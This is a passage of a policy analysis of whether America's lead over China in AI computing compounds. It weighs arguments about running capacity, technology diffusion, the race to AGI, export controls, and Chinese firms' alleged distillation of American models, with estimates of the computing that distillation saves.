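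The lead can also widen because *a* differs between the two countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects Huawei's annual output of AI computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. That would be strong evidence of a widening production gap, but the gap comes from limits on Chinese chipmaking and from Nvidia's growth, not from the work that AI systems do. It could narrow if the controls failed. Heim reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million pieces of AI chip silicon for Huawei through a proxy company, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, or a tenth of the world stock at the start of the AI 2027 forecast.

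### Productivity at home

Heim expects AI workers to raise productivity in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and industrial robotics, which would strengthen the American economy over time. These gains can preserve the lead only if the leader's extra instances do useful work beyond the most valuable tasks, since the follower will assign its own instances to those.

The American lead would keep growing only if the United States invested the gains from its additional AI labour in more chips or something else that raises growth, and each round of investment returned at least as much as the one before. If the additional labour made the economy 10% larger than it would have been, and growth then went back to its old rate, the country would be permanently richer but would not keep pulling away. Heim asserts that the advantage compounds but gives no estimate of these returns.

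The leader also has to use its instances about as well as the follower does. Astral Codex Ten accepts that America's compute advantage leads to better models, but says China is more likely to dominate applications because it is already ahead in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. If a Chinese factory gets twice as much value from each instance as an American office does, a sixfold American lead in instances becomes a threefold lead in value.

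### Faster AI research

More chips let a country's researchers run more experiments. They also let it run more AI systems that do research themselves or write training data for new models. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, Egan (2025) describes these uses as a flywheel in which the best models help design their successors and whoever has the most compute benefits most. For the same reason, Somala argues that export controls should cover the chips China uses to run models as well as those it uses for training.

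However, the AI Futures Project's own model suggests that the number of AI researchers matters less than Heim's comparison implies. In the model, AI multiplies the research workforce a thousandfold, with every member as productive as the best human researchers, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because the researchers share limited compute for testing their ideas. This supports the view that compute is decisive in research, but weakens the case that ten times as many virtual researchers produce ten times the progress. A leader with more chips can run more researchers and more experiments, but must divide the chips between them.

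Whether this channel widens the lead depends heavily on secrecy. The AI Futures Project thinks methods leak so readily through papers, staff moves and use of the finished models that the big companies in both countries stay within about a year of each other. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 19 months without adding any chips. If the follower's compute also grew 2.25-fold a year, the global rate in the AI 2027 forecast, it could match that model in about ten months.

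That calculation assumes both countries use the same methods and devote the same share of their chips to training. It gives a delay somewhat longer than the seven months Just Security reported for Chinese models, and China may have made up the difference by concentrating its chips and by distillation. The delay stays constant as long as the ratio of the two countries' compute does. It would lengthen only if the leader kept its discoveries to itself or increased its lead in chips. Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month American lead in 2028 therefore depends on Washington cutting off China's access to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the outputs of American models.

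The leader must also keep making discoveries. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, additional compute produces less and less progress, and k could be below 1 even with perfect secrecy.

### More companies at the frontier

Heim argues that plentiful compute lets the United States support a variety of leading AI companies and experiment with more approaches. This preserves a lead only if the companies explore ideas that a single national project would miss. The lead grows only if their successes also spread faster within the country than abroad. The leakiness that the AI Futures Project describes makes this harder, since a follower can adopt the approach that succeeded without repeating those that failed.

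Having many companies also divides the leading country's chips among them. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced compute, with about 15% at Google and 5 to 10% at OpenAI. It estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1%.

It isn't clear that a shortage of chips has limited the number of Chinese AI companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI rightly treats this as a huge handicap, but both companies kept developing models on those budgets, alongside DeepSeek, Moonshot and much larger firms such as Alibaba. These companies may be too far behind to count as frontier companies, in which case the shortage limits their quality more than their number.

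### Services and chips sold abroad

A country with more compute than it needs at home can sell AI services to other countries or build data centres for them. Egan thinks this brings lasting influence because data centres are expensive and difficult to replace, while customers can switch models fairly easily. Heim gave the example of the software platform GitHub, which switched from an OpenAI model to Anthropic's Claude. Egan compares a dominant provider's influence to American power over the dollar-based financial system, which helped Washington cut Iranian banks off from international payment messages in 2012. A dominant AI provider could similarly set security requirements and rules for acceptable use.

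The channel preserves the American lead if foreign customers find it costly to switch and if China needs nearly all its chips at home. The first condition has some support, since Huawei still supplied 30% of the world's telecommunications equipment when Egan wrote, despite years of American campaigning against the company. But that example also shows that customers will choose a Chinese supplier, and Egan says many countries accept inferior technology when the alternatives cost too much or are too complicated to obtain.

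The second condition depends partly on American policy. In the less favourable of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China exports its older chips because it can meet demand at home with American ones, which it buys under licence, smuggles in or uses remotely.

Foreign sales increase the lead only if their revenue pays for more capacity than they use up. A chip serving a customer in Brazil is not running an instance for an American company at that moment. Chips that foreign governments own are even less available to American companies. Egan describes an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and she wants safeguards to prevent the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute. Such sales may well extend American influence, but they don't directly add to the number of systems the United States can run.

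### The argument in 2026

Heim does not seem to have revised his argument in 2026, although Chinese models had not caught up as he expected. This does not undermine his reasoning about the number of AI systems each country can run, but it makes the case where both countries have equally good models more hypothetical. It also fits the accounts of Amodei and the AI Futures Project somewhat better, since both expected a chip shortage to hold back the models themselves. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's essay still had its original estimates of how companies divide the world's chips.

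In January 2025 Amodei called a durable advantage possible. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, stated without that qualification that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead in AI. Anthropic now argues that AI systems increasingly do AI research, but it offers no measurement showing that the advantage grows faster than the country behind can catch up.

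Other policy analysts also treat compute as the main measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes compute as the principal unit for judging technological competition between the United States and China. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the publications draw on the same people. Egan thanks Heim for comments on her draft and based her flywheel diagram partly on an earlier RAND commentary he co-wrote.

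## The views that something other than running capacity decides

Several groups of analysts doubt that the country able to run the most AI systems will win. Some expect the winner to be the country whose businesses and government use AI the most, because spare chips don't help an economy in which people haven't learned how to use them. Others think a single sufficiently capable model could decide the competition before the number of systems each country can run matters much. Still others accept that running capacity is important but expect China to catch up.

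### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries become technological leaders far more by spreading new technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, can be used in most industries and deliver their full benefits only when those industries make changes of their own. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding gives the example of electricity, which raised productivity once power generation improved, factories reorganised and households bought appliances such as washing machines. He told The Wire China that analysts of international politics tend to focus on innovation, the first practical use of an invention, and neglect diffusion, its spread among users.

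One of his historical cases is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Ding attributes America's rise to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which shape metal, whereas other accounts of the period often concentrate on new industries such as electricity and chemicals. American manufacturers adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry and used them to make interchangeable parts, which are uniform enough that any one fits any copy of the product. Factories then needed much less hand-fitting by skilled workers, and a customer could repair a machine by buying a single part. Methods that worked for firearms also worked for sewing machines and bicycles. Ding argues that the spread of these methods helped the American economy keep growing faster than Britain's or Germany's, even though the United States did not dominate the most important inventions of the time.

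The case is a good reason not to judge countries by their breakthroughs. It is less clearly a reason not to judge them by their chips, because machine tools were also physical equipment that a country needed in large numbers. Someone who thinks running capacity is decisive could reasonably argue that chips play the same role in AI.

Ding's theory does conflict with the argument from running capacity over which runs out first, the chips or the work that organisations know how to give them. Suppose that American chips could run 60 million instances and Chinese chips 10 million, but each economy had organised useful work for only 8 million. Both would use 8 million, and the remaining American chips would add nothing. If each economy could use 100 million, the United States would benefit from its full sixfold lead. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured which limit either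 economy would reach first.

### China's bet on deployment

China's government has made AI adoption an explicit goal through AI Plus, a national plan announced in August 2025 to bring AI into production and daily life. At Davos, the Chinese academic Gong Ke gave the plan's targets as 70% penetration of AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026). According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Gong also said that the plan mentions neither AGI nor chips, and that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on adoption. Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes a focus on six critical sectors and an ambition to complete an AI-powered industrial revolution within a decade.

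A penetration rate normally counts every user of a technology, however little they use it. A factory with one agent that sorts email might count the same as a factory with hundreds of agents planning its production. So China might meet these targets with a modest number of chips, but the benefits would also be modest.

In April 2026 testimony that Brookings published, Kyle Chan describes China's focus on deployment as both a preference and a response to its circumstances. Chinese companies have less computing power and capital than American ones, so they work on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them and building them into physical products. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan acknowledges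 that Waymo and Tesla lead the world in autonomous driving but thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match China's production.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American and Chinese governments as holding different theories of how countries win at AI. In its account, the United States is betting that the most capable models bring a strategic advantage that rivals cannot overcome, while China is betting that wide adoption, cheap models and AI in physical systems will matter more. The bank still puts the United States ahead overall, but judges that China is gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse. Its scorecard rests on qualitative judgement. The report's more useful observation is that the productivity gains meant to justify American spending on AI have not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. That is what one would expect if organisations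 change more slowly than chips arrive, although it may be too early for the gains to show.

Some Chinese scholars make the same contrast. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes the American pursuit of AI as a quest for divine enlightenment. He prefers China's specialised systems, which he expects to bring tangible returns.

Deployment in factories might also compensate for a shortage of chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which Chinese manufacturers use AI, generate data about their production and use the data to improve the models. China lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which encourages them to collect it. American controls on advanced chips do little to interrupt this cycle, and open models reduce the compute that each factory needs. An American factory can download the same models but not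 another company's production data. If such data proved more valuable than running more instances of a model, China would have an advantage that a count of chips leaves out.

### How well China spreads technology

Ding himself argues in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that China is far worse at getting technologies widely adopted than at developing them, much as the Soviet Union was in the 1960s. ChinaTalk reports that he expects a country with this "diffusion deficit" to have more trouble sustaining its rise than its inventions would suggest.

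There seem to be no figures that measure firms' use of AI in the same way in the United States and China. The closest comparison is for cloud computing, through which many businesses access AI. Ding reports that over 85% of American firms used it in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. In an international index of access to information technology and its use, the United States ranked 16th and China 83rd. Ding also estimates that China has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and that American universities and companies co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts between 2015 and 2019.

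These figures may be a poor guide to 2026, since most of them describe an economy without chatbots or AI agents. Ding's evidence that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots may also be out of date, since it comes from a 2019 report. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, gives newer figures in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society. He puts China's share of the world's industrial robot installations at 54% and reports more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. The robot figure is a total for a very large manufacturing economy, so many firms might still have none, but China doesn't look like a country that avoids robots. Doubao is weaker evidence against Ding, who doubts adoption by ordinary businesses but already grants that China does well with consumer products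 such as mobile payments.

The obstacles he lists are partly political. Censorship rules fit language models poorly because a model can produce text on any subject a user raises. Large state-owned companies hesitate to hand their data to cloud providers, and rules on where data must stay make foreign cloud services harder for small firms to use. Guo and Xu (2026) point to an economic obstacle in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*. They think a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will keep China from leading any such revolution.

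Another obstacle on Ding's list is the expense of adapting large models to a company's needs and then using them. More chips would help with that, so adoption depends partly on compute.

Lennart Heim, who made the case for running capacity in the RAND commentary, agrees that wide deployment is what counts, but argues that the "number of AI employees an economy can deploy hinges directly on its compute resources". This is true of the maximum number, but it doesn't show that either country is near that maximum. An economy well below it would gain more from better management than from more chips. But if Ding is right about China, adoption also favours the United States, and he and Heim would agree that America is ahead but disagree about why.

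### The first country to a decisive capability

Many people in Washington expect the best model to decide the competition. They think AI will reach a level, usually identified as AGI, that lets its owner pull away from everyone else, perhaps by automating AI research or gaining military superiority. On this view, having many chips is valuable because it helps a country reach that level first. After that, its rival cannot catch up, however many instances it can run.

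Barath Harithas sets out this reasoning in the CSIS paper that proposes compute as the main unit of technological competition. He writes that strategic planners believe the first country to reach AGI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". But he thinks the right measure is whether China can bring together enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American one, not how many chips a country has in total.

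Harithas projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025. But he thought China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American ones at the time, and might keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, which does not require a country to have as many warheads as its opponent. China might also hide the effort by placing clusters at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. He suggested that Washington might not learn of a major Chinese advance until a year or two after it happened. He expected China's approach to fail in the long run, because a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would not be enough if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030.

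This way of thinking has influenced policy. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration emphasized denying technology to China because it assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got it first. The bank thinks the Trump administration has moved to a more flexible policy that does not depend on any one assumption about AI. The AI Futures Project goes further, writing that in a world like its own scenario, small differences in the enforcement of chip controls could determine whether the United States or China totally dominates the future.

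The view is right only if the leading country can make its lead permanent before the other catches up. Graylin argues that it could not. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, while the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive national security work. On these figures, China would have an equivalent model at least nine months before American forces could use the original for that work. He also mentions reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model.

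His estimate of the gap is at the low end. Chan puts it at several months or more, and Just Security put the average since 2023 at about seven months. After the release of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, the economics blog Noahpinion argued that American models were still better. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, said the gap "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent. A seven-month lead would still be shorter than the approval process, but a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would probably not wait for the usual approval.

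Graylin thinks the United States could lose its advantage within weeks or months unless it were prepared to use an untested system in an all-out first strike. Even a successful strike, he argues, would bring devastating retaliation. He notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He doesn't mention that the United States did not use those years to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, which also supports his case.

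His evidence from the market is less persuasive. He points out that users of the programming tool Cursor changed their favourite model almost every month in 2025, and that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. This shows that companies can't hold on to customers for long while several models are about equally good, but it is weak evidence about a system far better than any other. If such a system could do AI research, its lead might also grow, so the present gap would be a poor guide to how long a rival would need to catch up.

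Heim replies to those who focus on the best models that a narrow gap on benchmarks is "neither permanent nor strategically decisive". He was writing about Chinese models catching up in 2025, so his remark doesn't settle what would happen with AGI. Readers of Amodei's essay reached a stronger reply, which is that if the follower can copy a decisive model within a few months, the number of instances each side can run may matter again. That number would matter less for military uses that need only a few instances.

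The AI Futures Project replied to readers who thought it had underrated China's researchers and companies that "in the end, it all comes down to compute." It estimates that even having two to four times America's AI talent would barely affect the outcome, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But here, as in the rest of the group's argument, compute matters mainly because it helps a country build the best model first.

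### Why the gap might close

Some critics accept that chips are decisive but think China's shortage is temporary. They mainly argue that American export controls have given China a reason to build the industry it lacked. Chan told Congress that Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but that the restrictions on Huawei during the first Trump administration and the wider controls of 2022 and 2023 made building one an urgent national project. Chinese AI companies now work with Huawei and the chipmaker Cambricon to fit software to domestic hardware, which they had less reason to do when they could buy from Nvidia. Chan concludes that the controls slow China in the near term and may speed up its chip development later.

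Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, explains why the controls might not hold back production as much as Washington hoped. China can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, but its factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines by printing each layer in several passes. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung both used this technique for a time. It wastes more chips, but a factory can reduce the waste with practice, which the Chinese state will pay for. Japan and the Netherlands had also declined to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China. Those companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work and learn from it.

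Chinese designs supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. A domestic share can rise simply because a government has blocked imports, so this increase does not necessarily show rapid progress. China would close the gap with the United States only if its total computing power grew faster than America's.

The controls could reduce China's compute at first but increase it in the long run. Suppose, as an invented example, that they leave China with half the compute it would otherwise have but raise its compute growth from 40% to 60% a year. China would need a little over five years to reach the level it would have had without them. So critics can be right about the long run while the controls still give the United States several useful years. After those five years, China might still be far behind the United States.

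The controls might also narrow the gap by slowing American companies. According to JPMorganChase, leading AI companies have argued in Washington that export and investment restrictions cost them revenue they need to stay at the frontier. Nvidia would have a commercial interest in that argument, since it once supplied almost the whole Chinese market and the controls keep its best products out.

Recent events give little support to another argument against the controls, that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying it. The American commerce secretary's remarks suggested that none had been sold by the time Graylin wrote. If the Chinese government is willing to turn down better chips to protect its own industry, lifting the controls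 may no longer slow that industry much. Graylin concludes instead that denying China chips speeds up its search for alternatives and gives Washington less leverage in later negotiations.

China can also build and connect new power plants quickly, which Chan counts as an advantage over the United States. The AI Futures Project answers this kind of argument by saying that "the need for energy is downstream of the need for AI chips". A country with spare power and too few chips can't run more instances by building power stations. The group accepts that China's energy advantage is large and would matter more in the 2030s, but expects the United States to find enough power for 2027 and 2028. This answer is convincing only while chips are scarcer than the power to run them.

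Better software might also make up for weaker hardware. Chan describes Chinese companies storing model weights with fewer digits and redesigning attention so that long texts take less memory and computation. Graylin says a small Qwen model that runs on an iPhone performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier. If this continues, China could do the same work with fewer chips each year.

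China's rivals can make the same efficiency gains, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods. The Rhodium Group expected developers elsewhere to adopt DeepSeek's methods while continuing to buy as many chips as before. Shared efficiency helps China relative to the United States only if the Americans run out of worthwhile uses for the extra capacity, which depends on how widely AI is adopted. Harithas suggests that China might attempt something more radical, a new kind of algorithm that needs far less hardware.

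Graylin's optimism about Chinese hardware also fits poorly with *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference from his own institution, the Asia Society. In it, practitioners describe Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and one calls them "less than H100". Chinese companies still train their best models largely on foreign chips they access through partners abroad, and adapting models to domestic chips takes engineering time they could spend on something else.

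Supporters of the compute argument reply that the controls work despite their gaps. Heim writes in the RAND commentary that they "impose costs that have substantially slowed China's progress". Astral Codex Ten puts the American lead in total compute at tenfold and growing. Anthropic calls the limits on China's chip supply "incredibly successful", though it competes with Chinese developers and benefits from these limits, which reduce Nvidia's sales.

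The AI Futures Project is less confident that the lead will last by itself. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if the controls are weakly enforced, but thinks the United States could keep a strong lead until 2035 or later if they are strictly enforced. Its disagreement with those who expect China to catch up is therefore largely about how well Washington enforces the controls and whether the decisive advances in AI come before 2030.

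## How much of the leader's computing a copied answer carries with it

Output distillation can reduce how much computing a follower has to do, though it gives the follower no chips. The leader's chips produce the answers, which frees the follower's chips for other work. Training on those answers may also teach the student model to solve problems with less reasoning, or allow a small model to do work that used to need a large one. These savings weaken the case that running capacity is an advantage only if they are large and the leader can't achieve them too.

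### The alleged campaigns

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026, for Reuters) describes a letter from June in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic also asked Congress in the letter to close loopholes in the chip controls, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

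The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

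Together these come to about 190 million. The June letter covers some of the same weeks as the September figure for Alibaba, so adding the two would double-count some exchanges. The rise since February may reflect better detection as well as more copying. Exchanges also vary in size, from a one-word grade to a long program.

The accused companies have said little in public. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. That article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that Chinese companies had advanced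 through lawful data and better algorithms. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of using transcripts of Claude conversations that it had bought from data vendors.

In September, three American security agencies issued an advisory that called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The amount of computing the distillation campaigns transferred does not depend on whether they broke any rules.

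### What the queries save

As CNAS argues, distillation spares Chinese developers' limited compute because it runs on American infrastructure, but the amount seems to be small. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in the February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At 1,850 tokens per second, the speed DeepSeek published for its own model on an H800, one chip would need about seven years to generate 400 billion tokens, and 100 chips would need 25 days. Claude may take more computing per token than DeepSeek's model, and the calculation excludes the time spent reading prompts. But even if the work took ten times as much computing, 1,000 chips could do it in 25 days.

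If the 190 million exchanges in the September report were as long on average, then with the same tenfold allowance they would occupy about 800 chips for a year. China had roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of the AI 2027 forecast, so the queries would have saved it about 0.05% of a year's capacity.

The copier saves much more computing by not having to find good answers itself. A model trained on hard problems makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. Suppose a weak model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and a strong one solves it every second time. A developer using only the weak model needs 100 attempts per solution on average, while a copier using the strong model needs two. The leader has already paid for the research and training that made the strong model so reliable.

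Training on the collected answers doesn't take many chips either. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses. For 400 billion tokens and a student like DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, that is about 9 × 10²² operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would finish in under three days. The student's initial training takes far longer because it uses roughly ten trillion tokens by Ord's estimate, 25 times as many. So Anthropic's claim that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips applies mainly to building a capable student before distillation.

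None of this measures how much ability the copiers gained. CNAS compares the February haul with the worked solutions used to train R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, and writes that even if the three companies had split the haul, each company's share would be larger by "orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. The companies also took unequal shares. If their exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's came to less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than in R1's set, while MiniMax's came to at least 19 times that set.

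CNAS acknowledges that measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, which is closer to borrowing the leader's capacity. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Even at 25,000 tokens each, the top of Lambert's range, and with the tenfold allowance, those requests would have replaced only about 50 chips. Moonshot also kept some of the exchanges for training, so it may have wanted the data more than the capacity.

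### Learning to reason more briefly

A student that learns to reach good answers with less reasoning saves computing every time someone uses it. Over millions of tasks, these savings could far exceed the one-off saving on the queries. The method is one round of the retraining cycle that Ord described, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it long-to-short distillation.

Student models pick up the length of the reasoning they learn from. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) describes students trained on reasoning with up to 30% of the tokens removed. On school-level maths problems, their own reasoning shrank from 189 to 134 tokens. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reports reasoning up to 30% shorter in maths without lower accuracy. But *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that some ways of shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy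 in maths, though performance on general tasks held up.

*Muted Distillation* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better idea of what happens in office work. The experiment used a teacher with 397 billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The models were tested on OfficeQA Pro, which has 133 questions about roughly 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, and SpreadsheetBench, which has 400 spreadsheet tasks taken from Excel help forums. They attempted each task eight times. The training questions came from the same sources as the test questions but were different.

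| | OfficeQA Pro: correct | Tokens per attempt | SpreadsheetBench: correct | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.2% | 24,400 | 30.9% | 14,800 |
| Student imitating the teacher's solutions | 30.1% | 30,700 | 49.8% | 24,800 |
| Student after standard on-policy distillation | 35.0% | 36,000 | 55.5% | 19,500 |
| Student after muted distillation | 37.7% | 15,600 | 60.3% | 9,100 |
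| Teacher | 50.9% | 19,900 | 77.3% | 8,600 |

Plain imitation is the closest method to what a copier of a closed model can do. It made the student more capable, but not as brief as the teacher. The student's score on the Treasury questions more than doubled, but it wrote 26% more per attempt on those questions and 68% more on the spreadsheets. Tokens per correct answer (tokens per attempt divided by the share of correct attempts) fell from about 185,000 to 102,000 on the Treasury questions but stayed at roughly 50,000 on the spreadsheets.

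In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher scores each token of it. The training signal for token t is:

A(t) = log p_T(t) − log p_S(t)

Here p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the token. If p_T is higher than p_S, A is positive and training makes the student more likely to write the token. In the standard version, the teacher's input includes the student's reasoning as well as its actions. Zhang and colleagues found that a teacher given half-finished reasoning tended to prolong it, with more words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the student learned to do the same. Muted distillation removes the reasoning from the teacher's input and scores only the student's visible text and commands. The student then wrote less and scored higher than it had before training, using about 41,000 tokens per correct answer on the Treasury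 questions and 15,000 on the spreadsheets.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that a copier can't use this white-box method directly on a closed American model, which outputs only text. Claude also now summarises its reasoning to make transcripts less useful for training. But an American company has full access to its own models. If the leader used muted distillation and the follower only plain imitation, the leader would get 2.5 to 3.3 times as many correct answers from the same number of tokens on these tests, so a sixfold lead in tokens would become a 15 to 20-fold lead in correct answers.

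That is an extreme case, because a follower can distil in two steps. It can train a large model on the American model's text, then use muted distillation to train small students from it. Alibaba already has a suitable large model, the teacher in this experiment. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model.

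### Smaller models

Zhang and colleagues also trained a student with 27 billion parameters. It slightly outscored its much larger teacher on both tests, by 53.9% to 50.9% and 78.8% to 77.3%, at 31% and 48% of the teacher's cost. They chose the version of each student that scored best on these same tests, which inflates the students' scores, and the result covers only the kinds of task used in training.

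Those costs are based on the prices providers charge, and the savings in hardware look different. The teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. If the student uses all its 27 billion parameters, as its name suggests, it needs more arithmetic per token than the teacher. But it needs far less memory. At 4 bits per weight, the teacher's weights take about 199 GB, too much for one of Huawei's 950DT chips, while the student's take 13.5 GB. A follower could run the student on single chips and leave most of each chip's memory for conversations. That would be especially useful in a country with many small computing centres, which are poorly suited to large mixture-of-experts models.

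Small students still fail at much of the harder work. On a version of the spreadsheet test that uses entire workflows, all the 4-billion-parameter models completed fewer than 2% of the tasks, although muted distillation improved the accuracy of individual cells. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3 student of the same size learned from the text of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its score rose from 24% to 65% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but only from 35.7% to 36.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Perhaps a small model can learn how to work through a mathematics problem but has little room for scientific facts. A better teacher may not help. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites research showing that small students do not always gain from the strongest teacher.

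The hard tasks limit how much a country can save overall. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much as a large one per task and can handle 80% of the work, and the large model does the rest. The total cost falls to 28% of what it was, a 3.6-fold saving instead of a tenfold one. (This assumes that someone knows in advance which tasks the small model can handle.)

A developer can also save what a strong model has worked out as written instructions for a cheaper model to read before it starts, which requires no training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares attempts by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, and turns the differences into lessons for Luna. On spreadsheet tasks, these lessons closed 84% of the gap between the models, and Luna cost 8.3 times less per task than Terra. In a similar experiment, *Evidence Over Plans* (2026) estimates that having a strong model explore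 86 tasks cost $852 to $2,126, after which cheaper models could reuse its notes hundreds of times. Anyone who copies such notes benefits from the strong model's computing, because the expensive search happens once and later users skip it. The notes are useful only for tasks similar to the ones the strong model explored.

### When costs fall for both countries

The leader can also use small models, stored instructions and better serving software. Suppose it has 6 million chips and the follower has 1 million, and each chip runs two instances. The leader can then run 12 million instances and the follower 2 million. If both governments want a public service that needs 10 million instances, such as tutoring for every schoolchild, only the leader can provide it.

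If running an instance then takes a tenth as much computing in both countries, the leader can run 120 million instances and the follower 20 million. The ratio is still six to one, but the follower can now provide the service using half its chips. The leader's spare capacity has grown from 2 million instances to 110 million, but this is an advantage only if the leader has useful work for those extra instances.

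The same reasoning shows how long a lead in chips keeps a service out of the follower's reach. If the leader has R times as many chips and the cost of a given task falls by a factor of g every year, then with constant chip stocks the follower can afford the service later than the leader by:

delay in years = log R ÷ log g

With a sixfold lead, the delay is about nine months if costs fall tenfold a year and about 21 months if they fall 2.8-fold a year. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the time that a lead in chips can keep a rival from any particular ability, even though the ratio of instances doesn't change.

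It is uncertain how fast computing requirements fall. The 2.8-fold rate corresponds to the eight-month halving time for training compute that Egan cites. Graylin's claim that a small Qwen model on an iPhone matches the best models of a year earlier implies a much faster fall in the compute needed to run a model. The two rates differ partly because one is for training and the other is for running. A developer can use extra training compute to make a small model that takes less compute to run, so the compute needed for running can fall faster than the compute needed for training.

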